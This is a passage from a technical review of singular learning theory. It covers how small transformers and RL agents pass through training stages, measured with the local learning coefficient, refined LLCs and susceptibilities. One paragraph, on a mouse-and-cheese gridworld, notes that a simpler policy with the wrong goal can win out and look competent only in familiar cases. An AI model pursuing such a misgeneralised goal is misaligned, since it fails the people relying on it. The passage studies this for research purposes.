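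Carroll and colleagues trained models on M tasks, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and one model on an unlimited supply of tasks. Up to M = 128, the finished models behaved like the specialised method. From M = 362 upwards, they behaved like ridge regression. Between M = 16 and M = 128, the loss on new tasks first fell towards the level of ridge regression during training and then rose again. These models had approximated the general method before switching to the specialised one, which the final checkpoints alone could not have shown.

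In their explanation, ridge regression is simpler than the specialised method but less accurate on the listed tasks. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner keeps the simpler solution until n/log n exceeds the gap in LLC divided by the gap in loss. With very few tasks, however, the specialised method is both simpler and more accurate, so the learner does not go through ridge regression first. With very many tasks, the specialised method is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the switch should come extremely late.

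LLC estimates from the finished models mostly fit this account. The specialised solution's LLC rose with M and passed ridge regression's at about the point where the detour began. It then levelled off above M = 32, which surprised Carroll and colleagues. They suspect the transformers only partly learned the specialised method.

The theory also implies that, for any finite M, the specialised solution should eventually replace ridge regression, but in practice models above the threshold never switched. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons, which are limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to adapt, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but they reach no firm conclusion. Their account orders the cases correctly but doesn't predict the step at which a model will switch.

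### Regret in place of loss

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and receives rewards, so there are no correct answers from which to compute an ordinary loss. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used regret instead. If R(w) is the average reward of an agent with weights w, its regret is

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

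where R_max is the best achievable average. They defined a generalised posterior proportional to φ(w) exp(−nGₙ(w)), where φ is the prior, n counts recorded episodes and Gₙ is the regret estimated from them. The agent's earlier versions produced those episodes. The estimate therefore reweights each episode by how likely the candidate agent was to produce it, relative to the agent that did.

Elliott and colleagues proved that the free energy again has the form nGₙ + λ log n, with λ now measuring the degeneracy of the regret. The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the optimal average for its starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but it can fail in environments that involve chance, as many realistic ones do.

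They tested the idea on a mouse that moves around an 11-by-11 grid to reach a piece of cheese and earns more for arriving sooner. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent typically went through three stages, with these average LLC estimates over 25 runs:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was (28.4).
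2. It headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that was on a shortest route (126.2).
3. It took a shortest path to the cheese (328.7).

At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose. During the third stage the LLC drifted down again although the policy hardly changed, so the weights were still reorganising. Not every run followed the full sequence. In two settings where delay was penalised less, all runs went straight from the first stage to the third. Elliott and colleagues chose the main setting because it produced the most runs with two transitions.

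An agent whose training stopped in the second stage would look competent whenever the cheese was in the corner but would often fail elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues connect this to AI alignment because a simpler policy with the wrong goal can hold more of the posterior than the intended policy if its advantage in LLC exceeds n/log n times its extra regret. That result concerns the generalised posterior. To compare it with training, they set n to the number of episodes used so far, which is the batch size times the number of steps. They leave the exact relation between the posterior and training as an open problem. The experiment confirms that the LLC rises in dynamical transitions, but it doesn't locate the matching Bayesian ones.

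### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

A step of gradient descent does not add a data point, since training may pass over the same data many times. In the toy model, n stayed at 1,000 throughout training, so the posterior did not change while the network moved from one plateau to the next.

According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), gradient descent without noise may also stay stuck in a local minimum forever, whereas a Bayesian sampler eventually leaves it. The paper's Bayesian theory agrees with trained networks only after the researchers exclude the stuck runs. A sceptical commenter in *my impression of singular learning theory* accepts that SGD might be attracted to broad basins but sees no mechanism that would draw it to the most degenerate points, where many such basins meet. Even a defender of SLT, replying to Skalse in the discussion of *my criticism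 of singular learning theory*, lists the relation between the posterior and SGD as an unresolved question.

Theoretical replies start from the noise that random batches add to each step. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that SGD would amount to Langevin sampling if this noise were equally strong in every direction and everywhere in weight space. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that SGD with a constant step size ends up moving around an optimum, and that with the right settings the distribution of its positions approximates the posterior. However, their analysis assumes a quadratic minimum, and SLT is about minima that are not quadratic.

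Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, drop that requirement. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the volume of good weights and a second quantity describes how much of that volume SGD can reach. Under their assumptions, SGD settles into a tempered posterior, which is the posterior with its probabilities raised to a power. They trained many small networks on a toy dataset and used SGLD to approximate the true posterior. After the correction, the SGD and posterior distributions over groups of solutions nearly coincided. However, they chose one parameter of the correction by checking its fit to the SGD results, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the theory. The theory also doesn't fully cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge that the settled state may not exist. Because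 the theory is about late training, it can't be used to predict when an earlier transition will happen.

Other researchers have compared the end points directly. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated how often SGD arrives at a given function and how probable that function is under the posterior, given zero training error. The two correlated closely, with smaller differences that depended on the optimiser. (Skalse is a co-author. One can accept that SGD resembles Bayesian inference and still doubt that the LLC explains generalisation.)

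Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reached a less favourable result. They drew weights at random until a network classified all its training examples correctly, and found that networks trained with SGD generalised better than these random ones. They could use at most 32 training examples, because random guessing becomes too slow as the number of examples grows.

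Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used training sets of up to 600 examples. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, and they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the earlier disagreement came partly from dataset size, though image classifiers with two-valued weights are very different from language models. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* endorses a weaker claim that applies only between whole basins, namely that the random initial weights determine how runs divide among the basins and the optimiser searches within each one.

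All these comparisons concern where training ends, while the antecedent hypothesis is about how it gets there. Grokking is the most difficult case for the hypothesis. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data until a sudden improvement much later. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the memorising and generalising solutions both have almost no training loss, and the generalising one has the lower LLC. The two leading terms of the free energy therefore favour the generalising solution at essentially every sample size n, so they predict no crossing to match the late improvement. The paper does not equate training time with sample size. It uses SLT to determine which solution the posterior favours and leaves the timing to be explained by optimisation dynamics.

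Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off doesn't account for transitions that reduce complexity, although smaller terms in the free energy might. So a drop in the LLC can mark a real change, just as a rise can. Researchers can use either to find stages in a training run without assuming that the posterior went through the same sequence.

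## What stages do small transformers pass through, and which parts change?

A small transformer trained on ordinary text first learns which tokens tend to follow each other, then common short sequences, and then the induction circuit. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identified these stages from plateaus in the model's LLC curve. The paper showed that the LLC and the model change at about the same time, but did not test whether one causes the other.

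### How to find the stages

The method borrows an idea from Bayesian learning. While a posterior stays near one solution, its LLC is constant, and when the posterior moves to another solution, the LLC changes. Hoogland and colleagues expected the changes in real training to be more gradual, but still with short pauses between them. They looked for the pauses as follows:

1. Estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, with the same batches and the same random noise each time, so that chance in the sampling affects all checkpoints alike.
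2. Fit a smooth curve to the estimates.
3. Compute the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step, since the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on.
4. Place a boundary wherever the slope is zero. If the curve levels off and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach exactly zero. The flattest point then counts as a boundary if the slope there is below a chosen threshold.

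A developmental stage is the period between two boundaries.

The slope against log t is the ordinary slope multiplied by t, so using log t does not move the points where the slope is exactly zero. It does affect which near-plateaus pass the threshold, as do the amount of smoothing and the checkpoint spacing. Once researchers have fixed these choices, a program can find the boundaries without any information about what the model has learned. This is an advantage over measures designed for an already understood circuit, but someone still has to work out what changed in each stage.

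### Five stages in a language model

The language model has two layers of eight attention heads, no MLPs, and about 3 million weights. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on roughly 5 billion tokens. Its vocabulary contains only 5,000 tokens, so many words are split into several tokens.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
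| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Positions and common n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None |

During LM1, the model's predictions moved towards the bigram frequencies in the training data, which measure how often each token follows another. The predictions came closest at around step 900, when their loss measured against those frequencies was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. At that point the model relied almost entirely on the current token.

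In LM2 the model began to use token order. It has a learned vector for each position in the text, and setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. The model also got much better at predicting common n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux" or "Supreme". Hoogland and colleagues measured this by dividing the average loss on the nth token of ordinary text by the loss on the last token of 1,000 common n-grams. The ratio rose strongly for n = 3 and n = 4, so the improvement went beyond the model's general gain from having more context.

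A one-layer model showed the same changes at the same checkpoint, step 900. This was the second boundary in its LLC curve, not the first, because the estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why.

The beginnings of the induction circuit also date from LM2. For the circuit to work, the induction head must read what the previous-token head writes, and researchers can measure this from the weights alone. Let W_QK be the matrix with which the later head compares queries and keys, and W_OV the matrix with which the earlier head transforms what it copies. The composition score is

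‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if nothing that the earlier head writes affects the later head's keys. The heads that went on to form the circuit began to compose during LM2, at least 2,000 steps before the induction heads took shape. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations were in place before the outputs or the attention patterns changed measurably. For the attention patterns this may be slightly too strong, since they also report that some first-layer heads gave more attention to the previous token during LM2.

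The researchers knew which heads to look at because they had already studied the later checkpoints. The model has 64 pairs of heads, each with one head from the first layer and one from the second, and without that knowledge it would be harder to recognise a rising score for one pair as the start of a circuit.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found similar hidden progress in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. While performance was flat, the models often developed a partial solution, and their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel.

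During LM3 and LM4, the two first-layer heads in the induction circuit attended increasingly to the previous token. In LM4, two second-layer heads scored increasingly well on the prefix-matching test of Olsson and colleagues, and the model improved on their measure of in-context learning. LM4 lasted from about 0.9 to 1.7 billion training tokens, so the circuit formed earlier than in their models.

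The LLC fell slightly in LM3 even though the model was acquiring a new structure. Hoogland and colleagues suspect an interaction between heads but have not worked out an explanation. The stage is also less certain than the others. Hoogland and colleagues found LM1 to LM4 in all five of their runs with different seeds. But Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained three more models in the same way, and in some runs the LLC of the whole model did not fall at this point. When they measured the original run on other kinds of text, the fall sometimes flattened out and sometimes began 1,000 steps earlier. They think a small change in the sampler's settings is the likelier cause, which would make this boundary sensitive to those settings.

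LM5 covers two-thirds of the training run. In three of the five runs, the method split LM5 into two stages, but the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the split.

The researchers located the boundaries first and then looked for changes that matched them. Many properties of a model change during training, so some may match a boundary by chance. The match is most convincing for the induction circuit, because Olsson and colleagues had already defined the main measures on other models. A stricter test would fix all the measures in advance and compare the real boundaries with randomly placed ones. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

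### Falling complexity in a regression model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the same method to a transformer with about 50,000 weights, this time including MLPs. It learned regression problems like those of Carroll and colleagues, except that every sequence had a new task, so there was no fixed list of tasks to memorise. Each sequence contained eight pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of four numbers.

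| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions close to zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weaker on very large inputs |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further weakening on large inputs |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None |

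Like the language model, this one first learned the best prediction it could make without context, which is zero because the tasks average out to zero. In LR2 it learned to infer the task from the earlier pairs. Training runs with five different seeds all went through the same five stages, with very little variation. The first two stage boundaries are also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC adds the most information later in training.

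In LR3 and LR4 together, the loss fell by only 0.12 while the LLC fell by 56. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Meanwhile, many of its layer normalisation weights went to zero. Layer normalisation rescales the vector that enters a part of the network and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If that weight is zero, the entry carries no information about the input, and some or all of the weights that would have processed it can change without affecting the loss. Each freed weight that used to affect the loss quadratically lowers the LLC by 1/2.

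This collapse was strongest just before the output and spread to earlier layers during LR4. By then the model was computing its prediction from only a few entries in the residual stream. The collapse happened without weight decay, a common training method that pushes weights towards zero, so the cause must lie in the optimiser, the architecture or the data.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. In theory, the weights would have to reach exactly zero for the collapse to lower the LLC, but the estimator barely registers directions that are nearly flat, so very small weights could also have lowered the estimate. Some attention heads and the embeddings, which encode the inputs, became simpler too, and nobody has measured how much each change contributed to the fall.

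The falls in complexity are hard to explain with existing theory. Theories of deep linear networks describe training as a series of steps towards greater complexity. The free energy formula favours the later, simpler solution throughout training, as it does in grokking, so it gives no reason for the network to settle near the more complex one first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that one of the differences between Bayesian inference and gradient descent may be the cause, but regard a full explanation as an open problem.

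### The LLC of a single component

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. Wang and colleagues therefore defined refined LLCs, which describe one component, one kind of data, or both. Let v be the weights of the component and u all the other weights, so that the checkpoint is (u*, v*), and let L′ be the loss on a chosen data distribution q′. Keep u fixed at u*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby values of v for which

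L′(u*, v) < L′(u*, v*) + ε.

The refined LLC is

λ(v; q′) = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε goes to 0.

The LLC is weight-refined when measured over only some of the network's weights, v, and data-refined when measured on a data distribution, q′, that differs from the training distribution.

A component's refined LLC describes how tightly the loss constrains that component while the rest of the network stays fixed, so the refined LLCs of the parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole. For example, the loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin. Fixing either variable at zero leaves the square of the other, which also has an LLC of 1/2, so the parts add up to 1. The loss u²v² also has an LLC of 1/2 at the origin, but fixing either variable at zero makes the loss zero everywhere, so each part has an LLC of 0.

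To estimate it, Wang and colleagues sample only the component's weights, from

p(v) ∝ exp(−nβL′ₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²).

SGLD draws its batches from q′ and updates only v. The estimate is again nβ times the average rise in the loss, with the loss measured on q′.

The definition assumes that v* is a minimum of L′ within a small neighbourhood. A model trained on mixed text is generally not at a minimum for code alone, so this assumption is less likely to hold for the data-refined LLC than for the ordinary LLC. Susceptibilities, which later researchers measured on the same language model, involve only a slight shift in the data. Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps with no burn-in, settings that tend to make estimates too low. They don't vouch for the absolute values, but they believe that a head with a higher estimate than another probably has a higher true LLC too.

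### Heads with different functions follow different curves

Wang and colleagues applied refined LLCs to the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model. They number layers and heads from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. Later work has extended refined LLCs to Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights.

The researchers classified the heads without using the LLC, so that they could compare the curves with what the heads do. They ablated each head by replacing its output with its average, then collected the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose the most. A program checked these tokens against templates for repeated sequences, matching brackets and common phrases, and the researchers also read examples themselves.

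This procedure gave two previous-token heads, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. The other 11 are multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "prevent … from".

The refined LLC curves of the heads looked alike at first and then diverged. Heads with the same function tended to have curves with similar heights, shapes and peak times. Grouping the curves by similarity with clustering algorithms mostly confirmed this. In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. When the curves were sorted into more groups, the two heads that specialise in brackets and similar pairs also split off.

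The match was looser in the first layer. When the algorithms made only two groups, they put multigram head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads. This may be because the head's attention at step 8,500 was spread over the spaces in the text, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by looking at the results, because the standard measures of clustering quality work poorly with eight curves per layer. The three additional runs provided a better check. Groups fitted to the first run mostly classified the heads in these runs correctly, with some mistakes in the first layer.

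The final values also fit the idea that the LLC measures complexity. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, had lower refined LLCs than heads that memorise many phrases. Among the multigram heads, the refined LLC rose with the number of different multigrams that Wang and colleagues counted. A copying rule takes the same amount of information to describe however many sequences it applies to, whereas each memorised phrase adds more. The counts cover only the tokens whose predictions worsened most after ablation, and 11 heads are a small sample.

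### Code separates two induction heads

Data refinement can distinguish heads that look the same on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted how the heads' refined LLCs would differ between computer code and general text. They expected multigram heads to have lower LLCs on code, because many of the phrases these heads memorise are rare there, and induction heads to have higher ones, because variable names and syntax repeat constantly.

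At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same refined LLC on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. This suggested that 1:6 specialises in patterns common in code. To check this, Wang and colleagues ablated each head and compared the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. The comparison used selected examples, so it supports the direction of the difference between the heads but doesn't measure its size.

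The curves on code also suggested that induction head 1:7 formed several thousand steps before 1:6, a difference that isn't visible in the stages of the whole model. Wang and colleagues tested the timing by ablating one of the two heads and measuring the in-context learning that remained. With 1:7 ablated, the remaining improvement came at about the time the curve for 1:6 peaked. With 1:6 ablated, it came at about the time the curve for 1:7 peaked.

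It is less clear that code in the training data caused 1:6 to specialise. Wang and colleagues say only that code may have influenced it significantly, and testing this directly would require training the same model on data with less code. Two of the four runs they compared produced only one induction head and one previous-token head, so those runs had no pair of induction heads that could specialise differently.

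### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a circuit they had not known about. The two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model at around LM3. They reasoned that heads in different layers might start to jointly predict more complex multigrams at that point, and that this might displace simpler patterns the heads had already memorised.

To look for the displacement, they trained a one-layer model and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. The loss then measures how much the two-layer model's predictions differ from the one-layer model's. Heads in a single layer can't build on each other's output, so this version of the LLC mostly reflects simple patterns.

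Early in training, the heads had similar refined LLCs on the one-layer model's predictions and on ordinary text. From around LM3, the values on the predictions fell relative to those on ordinary text. The fall was largest for the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, unsurprisingly, since those heads were taking on new functions. It was also large for the first-layer multigram heads, which ablation had shown to be involved mainly in multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that these heads lose some of their simple patterns and begin to pass information to second-layer multigram heads.

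Ablations at two checkpoints support the first half of this account. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, those words had disappeared from the list of tokens it affected most, and closing brackets had become prominent there. The prediction of "ago" after a phrase like "one year" moved from head 0:0 to head 1:0, and 0:0 then helped predict "ago" only where it completes a word, as in "Santiago".

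For the second half, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which isolates the effect of some heads on one other head. They applied it to head 1:5, which specialises in closing brackets. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads, recorded 1:5's resulting output, and inserted only this output into an otherwise normal run of the model. Any increase in the loss must therefore come from 1:5 losing its input from those heads.

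On artificial sentences with nested brackets, the loss increased from about the predicted time. On sentences without nesting, an effect appeared during LM4 but had mostly disappeared by the end of LM5. Nesting plausibly requires more cooperation, because the model has to track which brackets are still open.

This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because it comes from an intervention on the network. But it covers only one of the six multigram heads in the second layer. For the others, the main evidence is that their composition scores with the first-layer multigram heads rose together during LM4. Wang and colleagues also haven't worked out how the heads match nested brackets.

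### Could simpler measures find the same changes?

Wang and colleagues also computed the trace of the Hessian for the whole language model and for each head. The whole-model trace showed the boundaries between LM1 and LM2 and between LM3 and LM4, but not the one between LM2 and LM3. The per-head traces separated some types of head. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the LLC estimate uses losses at many nearby points. The two are unlikely to share the same errors, so the boundaries they agree on are more credible.

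The trace needed less tuning than the LLC, but its curves were noisier, especially on code. The results for the Hessian rank were inconclusive. Estimating the rank requires deciding how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero, and Wang and colleagues found no obvious cut-off.

Ablation takes less compute than estimating the refined LLC and gives some of the same information. In one variant, the researcher replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. By the end of training, the resulting scores ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC did. The ablation scores showed more clearly that head 0:0 was unusual for much of training, but they didn't distinguish induction head 1:6 from the multigram heads as well as the refined LLC did.

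Even ordinary loss curves can show the stages if researchers choose the right comparison. The formation of the induction circuit is visible in the loss on code, and the multigram stage is visible in the distance between the model's predictions and those of a one-layer model. Researchers need some idea of what to look for to make these comparisons, but not to use the LLC of the whole model.

The trace may also miss some information about curvature. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies models that learn to predict line breaks by keeping a count of characters. Ablating the part of the representation that encodes the count had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the structure formed. During the transition, the loss landscape briefly had a direction of negative curvature, in which the loss bends downwards like the path over a mountain pass.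 Many positive curvatures can easily obscure a single negative one in the trace.

The line-break experiments also changed how training began, and starting with smaller weights slowed the transition. Hoogland and colleagues leave a causal test of their hypothesis to future work. Such a test would have to change the landscape's degeneracy and then check whether the heads form at a different time.

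## What do susceptibilities reveal about a network?

A susceptibility measures how one component of a network would respond to a slight change in the training data. It is roughly the rate at which the component's refined LLC changes as the data distribution shifts. In the two-layer language model with the five stages, researchers have used susceptibilities to recover the induction circuit and to find a structure that earlier work had missed.

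### From magnets to networks

The term "susceptibility" comes from physics. In a magnet at a fixed temperature, each arrangement of the atomic spins has a probability proportional to exp(−β(E − HM)), where E is the arrangement's energy without an outside field, M is its magnetisation, H is the strength of the field and β is the inverse temperature. The magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which the average of M rises as H increases from zero. This rate equals β times the variance of M at H = 0, so a physicist can predict the magnet's response to a weak field from how much M fluctuates without one.

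Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks. Settings of the weights take the place of spin arrangements, and a change in the data takes the place of the field. Mix a small fraction h of another distribution q′, such as computer code, into the training distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′.

If the loss is L on q and L′ on q′, the loss on the mixture is L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The posterior probability of a setting w contains the factor exp(−nβL(w)), so the mixing multiplies it by exp(−nβhΔL(w)). For small h, after rescaling so that the probabilities still add up to 1, the multiplier is about

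1 − nβh(ΔL(w) − ⟨ΔL⟩),

where angle brackets stand for the posterior average. Weights that do worse than average on the new data lose probability, and the others gain it.

Now take any quantity φ(w) that depends on the weights. (Here φ is an observable, no longer the prior.) Its average after the mixing is about

⟨φ⟩ − nβh Cov(φ, ΔL),

where Cov(φ, ΔL) = ⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ is the covariance. The susceptibility χ is the derivative of the average with respect to h, divided by nβ:

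χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

The right-hand side involves only the unperturbed posterior, so researchers can draw one set of weight samples with SGLD, measure their loss on many other datasets, and estimate the response to each without retraining the network or sampling again.

What a susceptibility measures depends on the observable φ. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) explains that it measures how training examples influence each other when φ is the loss on a single example, and that it links parts of the model to patterns in the data when φ is tied to a component.

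### Expression and suppression

For a component C, Baker and colleagues define φ as the rise in the overall loss, L(w) − L(w*), when only the weights of C move away from the checkpoint w*. They change the data by giving extra weight to one token y in one context x. ΔL is then the loss on that token minus the average loss, and χ is the per-token susceptibility.

Suppose three equally likely samples of a head's weights give component losses of 1, 2 and 3, and relative token losses of 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The averages are 2 and 0, so the covariance is

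[(−1)(0.2) + (0)(0) + (1)(−0.2)] / 3 ≈ −0.13,

and χ ≈ +0.13. The disturbances that do the most damage overall also make this token more likely. In its trained state, then, the head seems to work against the token, perhaps by favouring a different one. Baker and colleagues call this suppression. A negative χ means that damaging the head tends to make the token less likely, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. They call this expression. They read the signs after subtracting each head's average, so a token counts as suppressed only relative to other tokens.

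Susceptibilities depend on the context as well as the token. In scientific papers, for example, head 0:0 has positive susceptibilities for the word "to" but negative ones for the same letters inside a typesetting command.

The real calculation differs from the example in one respect. The averages involving φ come from samples in which only the component's weights vary, but ⟨ΔL⟩ comes from samples in which all the weights vary. Rearranging the formula gives

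χ = −Cov_C(φ, ΔL) + ⟨φ⟩_C (⟨ΔL⟩_all − ⟨ΔL⟩_C),

where the subscripts show which weights vary. The second term is positive for a token whose relative loss is higher when the whole network is disturbed than when only C is. A positive susceptibility can therefore arise even if the component does nothing to oppose the token.

Each component needs its own sampling run, which makes the method expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on the 384 attention heads of a single Pythia-1.4B checkpoint. They also say that the effect of the SGLD settings on the estimates remains poorly understood.

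### The response matrix

A response matrix has one row per token in context and one column per head. Baker and colleagues built one for each layer of the two-layer model, which has eight heads per layer. They used 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, including patents, emails and code. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the rows differ most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found.

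| Principal component | Variance, first layer | Variance, second layer | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets against various others |

The second principal component separates the heads by function. It gives positive loadings (weights) to the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first layer, and to the two induction heads in the second. All the other heads have negative loadings. There are 127 ways to split each layer's eight heads into two groups, so an exact match with the induction circuit in both layers is unlikely to be luck. Baker and colleagues found the circuit in the same way in all four training runs they examined. The match requires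 counting the current-token head as part of the circuit, although the basic induction mechanism doesn't need one. The researchers could recognise the circuit only because earlier work had identified its heads.

The imbalance in variance shows that susceptibilities mostly rise and fall together across heads. The first principal component has nearly equal loadings on every head, so it barely distinguishes them. Almost all the information that does is in the remaining 5% of the variance in the first layer and 1% in the second. Patterns with such a small share of the variance can still matter to the computation, but they are easier to lose in sampling noise, so it is important that the runs agree.

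Baker and colleagues think the first principal component reflects the task of splitting text into words. The definition of χ may also contribute, because it includes the product ⟨φ⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩_all. This is one number for the head times one number for the token, so it adds the same pattern to every column once the columns are on the same scale. Word endings and repeated sequences are usually easy to predict, and disturbing every weight would plausibly damage those predictions more than most. The product would then be large for the tokens at the positive end of the first principal component. If the product dominates, the component measures how easily a prediction is damaged, and the 16 heads are not all suppressing word endings.

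A comparison with ablation is also hard to interpret. For two heads and two kinds of text, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablating the head. They take this to suggest that susceptibilities contain new information. But removing a head that helps predict a token should usually hurt that prediction, so the two measures should correlate at least somewhat. It is therefore safer to treat "expression" and "suppression" as names for the two signs of a susceptibility than as descriptions of a mechanism.

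### Following the matrix through training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked the same model's response matrix during training. They combined the heads of both layers in one matrix, with 16 numbers for each of 260,000 tokens. The first principal component explained 98.81% of the variance at step 900 and 95.19% at the end of training, which fits the earlier finding that the heads start out alike and then specialise.

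The induction circuit appeared gradually. The average susceptibility of induction patterns began to rise slowly around step 2,000, when the composition scores of the circuit's heads also began to rise. Susceptibility then rose rapidly shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens grew from 2.3% to 6.4%.

To look for unknown structures, Wang and colleagues drew maps with UMAP, a method that places points in two or three dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (spaces, line breaks and tabs) had separated from the rest. By the end of training, it had rejoined the main body as a protrusion, which the researchers named the spacing fin. Its tokens are spaces that follow other spaces, as in indented code. Tokens further out on the fin tend to follow more spaces,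 sometimes hundreds.

Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned to tell spaces apart and count them. They don't know how it does this, and no small set of heads seems to be responsible. The model's tokeniser, which turns many spaces into separate tokens, probably makes the structure more prominent than it would be in other models.

UMAP can distort large distances and create false clusters, so the fin needs evidence from outside the map. It isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which explain 98.4% of the variance. Wang and colleagues therefore redrew the map with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. In a check that doesn't depend on UMAP, they also averaged the raw susceptibilities of spacing tokens and found that the averages shift as the number of preceding spaces grows.

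All four runs ended with a fin, but how it formed is less certain, because the tokens broke away from the main body before forming it in only two of them. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers stunted the fin by changing the training data. This makes it more likely that the fin results from learning, but it doesn't explain the computation behind it.

### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues looked for groups of tokens without relying on a map. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and then proceeded as follows:

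1. Put all the heads on the same scale, then subtract from each token its average across heads. This removes the shared variation that dominates the first principal component.
2. Link each token to its nearest neighbours.
3. Search for groups with many links inside and few links to the outside.

The search found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of one token, such as an asterisk that means multiplication and an asterisk that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Gordon and colleagues inspected 30 random clusters and judged that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

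They explain the clusters by breaking the data distribution into basic patterns, called modes. Up to a constant, a token's susceptibilities are a sum over modes, where each term is how strongly the mode accounts for the token multiplied by how strongly the model responds to the mode. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore be close together, provided the model has learned the relevant patterns. No one can compute all the modes of real text, so this explains why clusters might form but doesn't predict which ones will.

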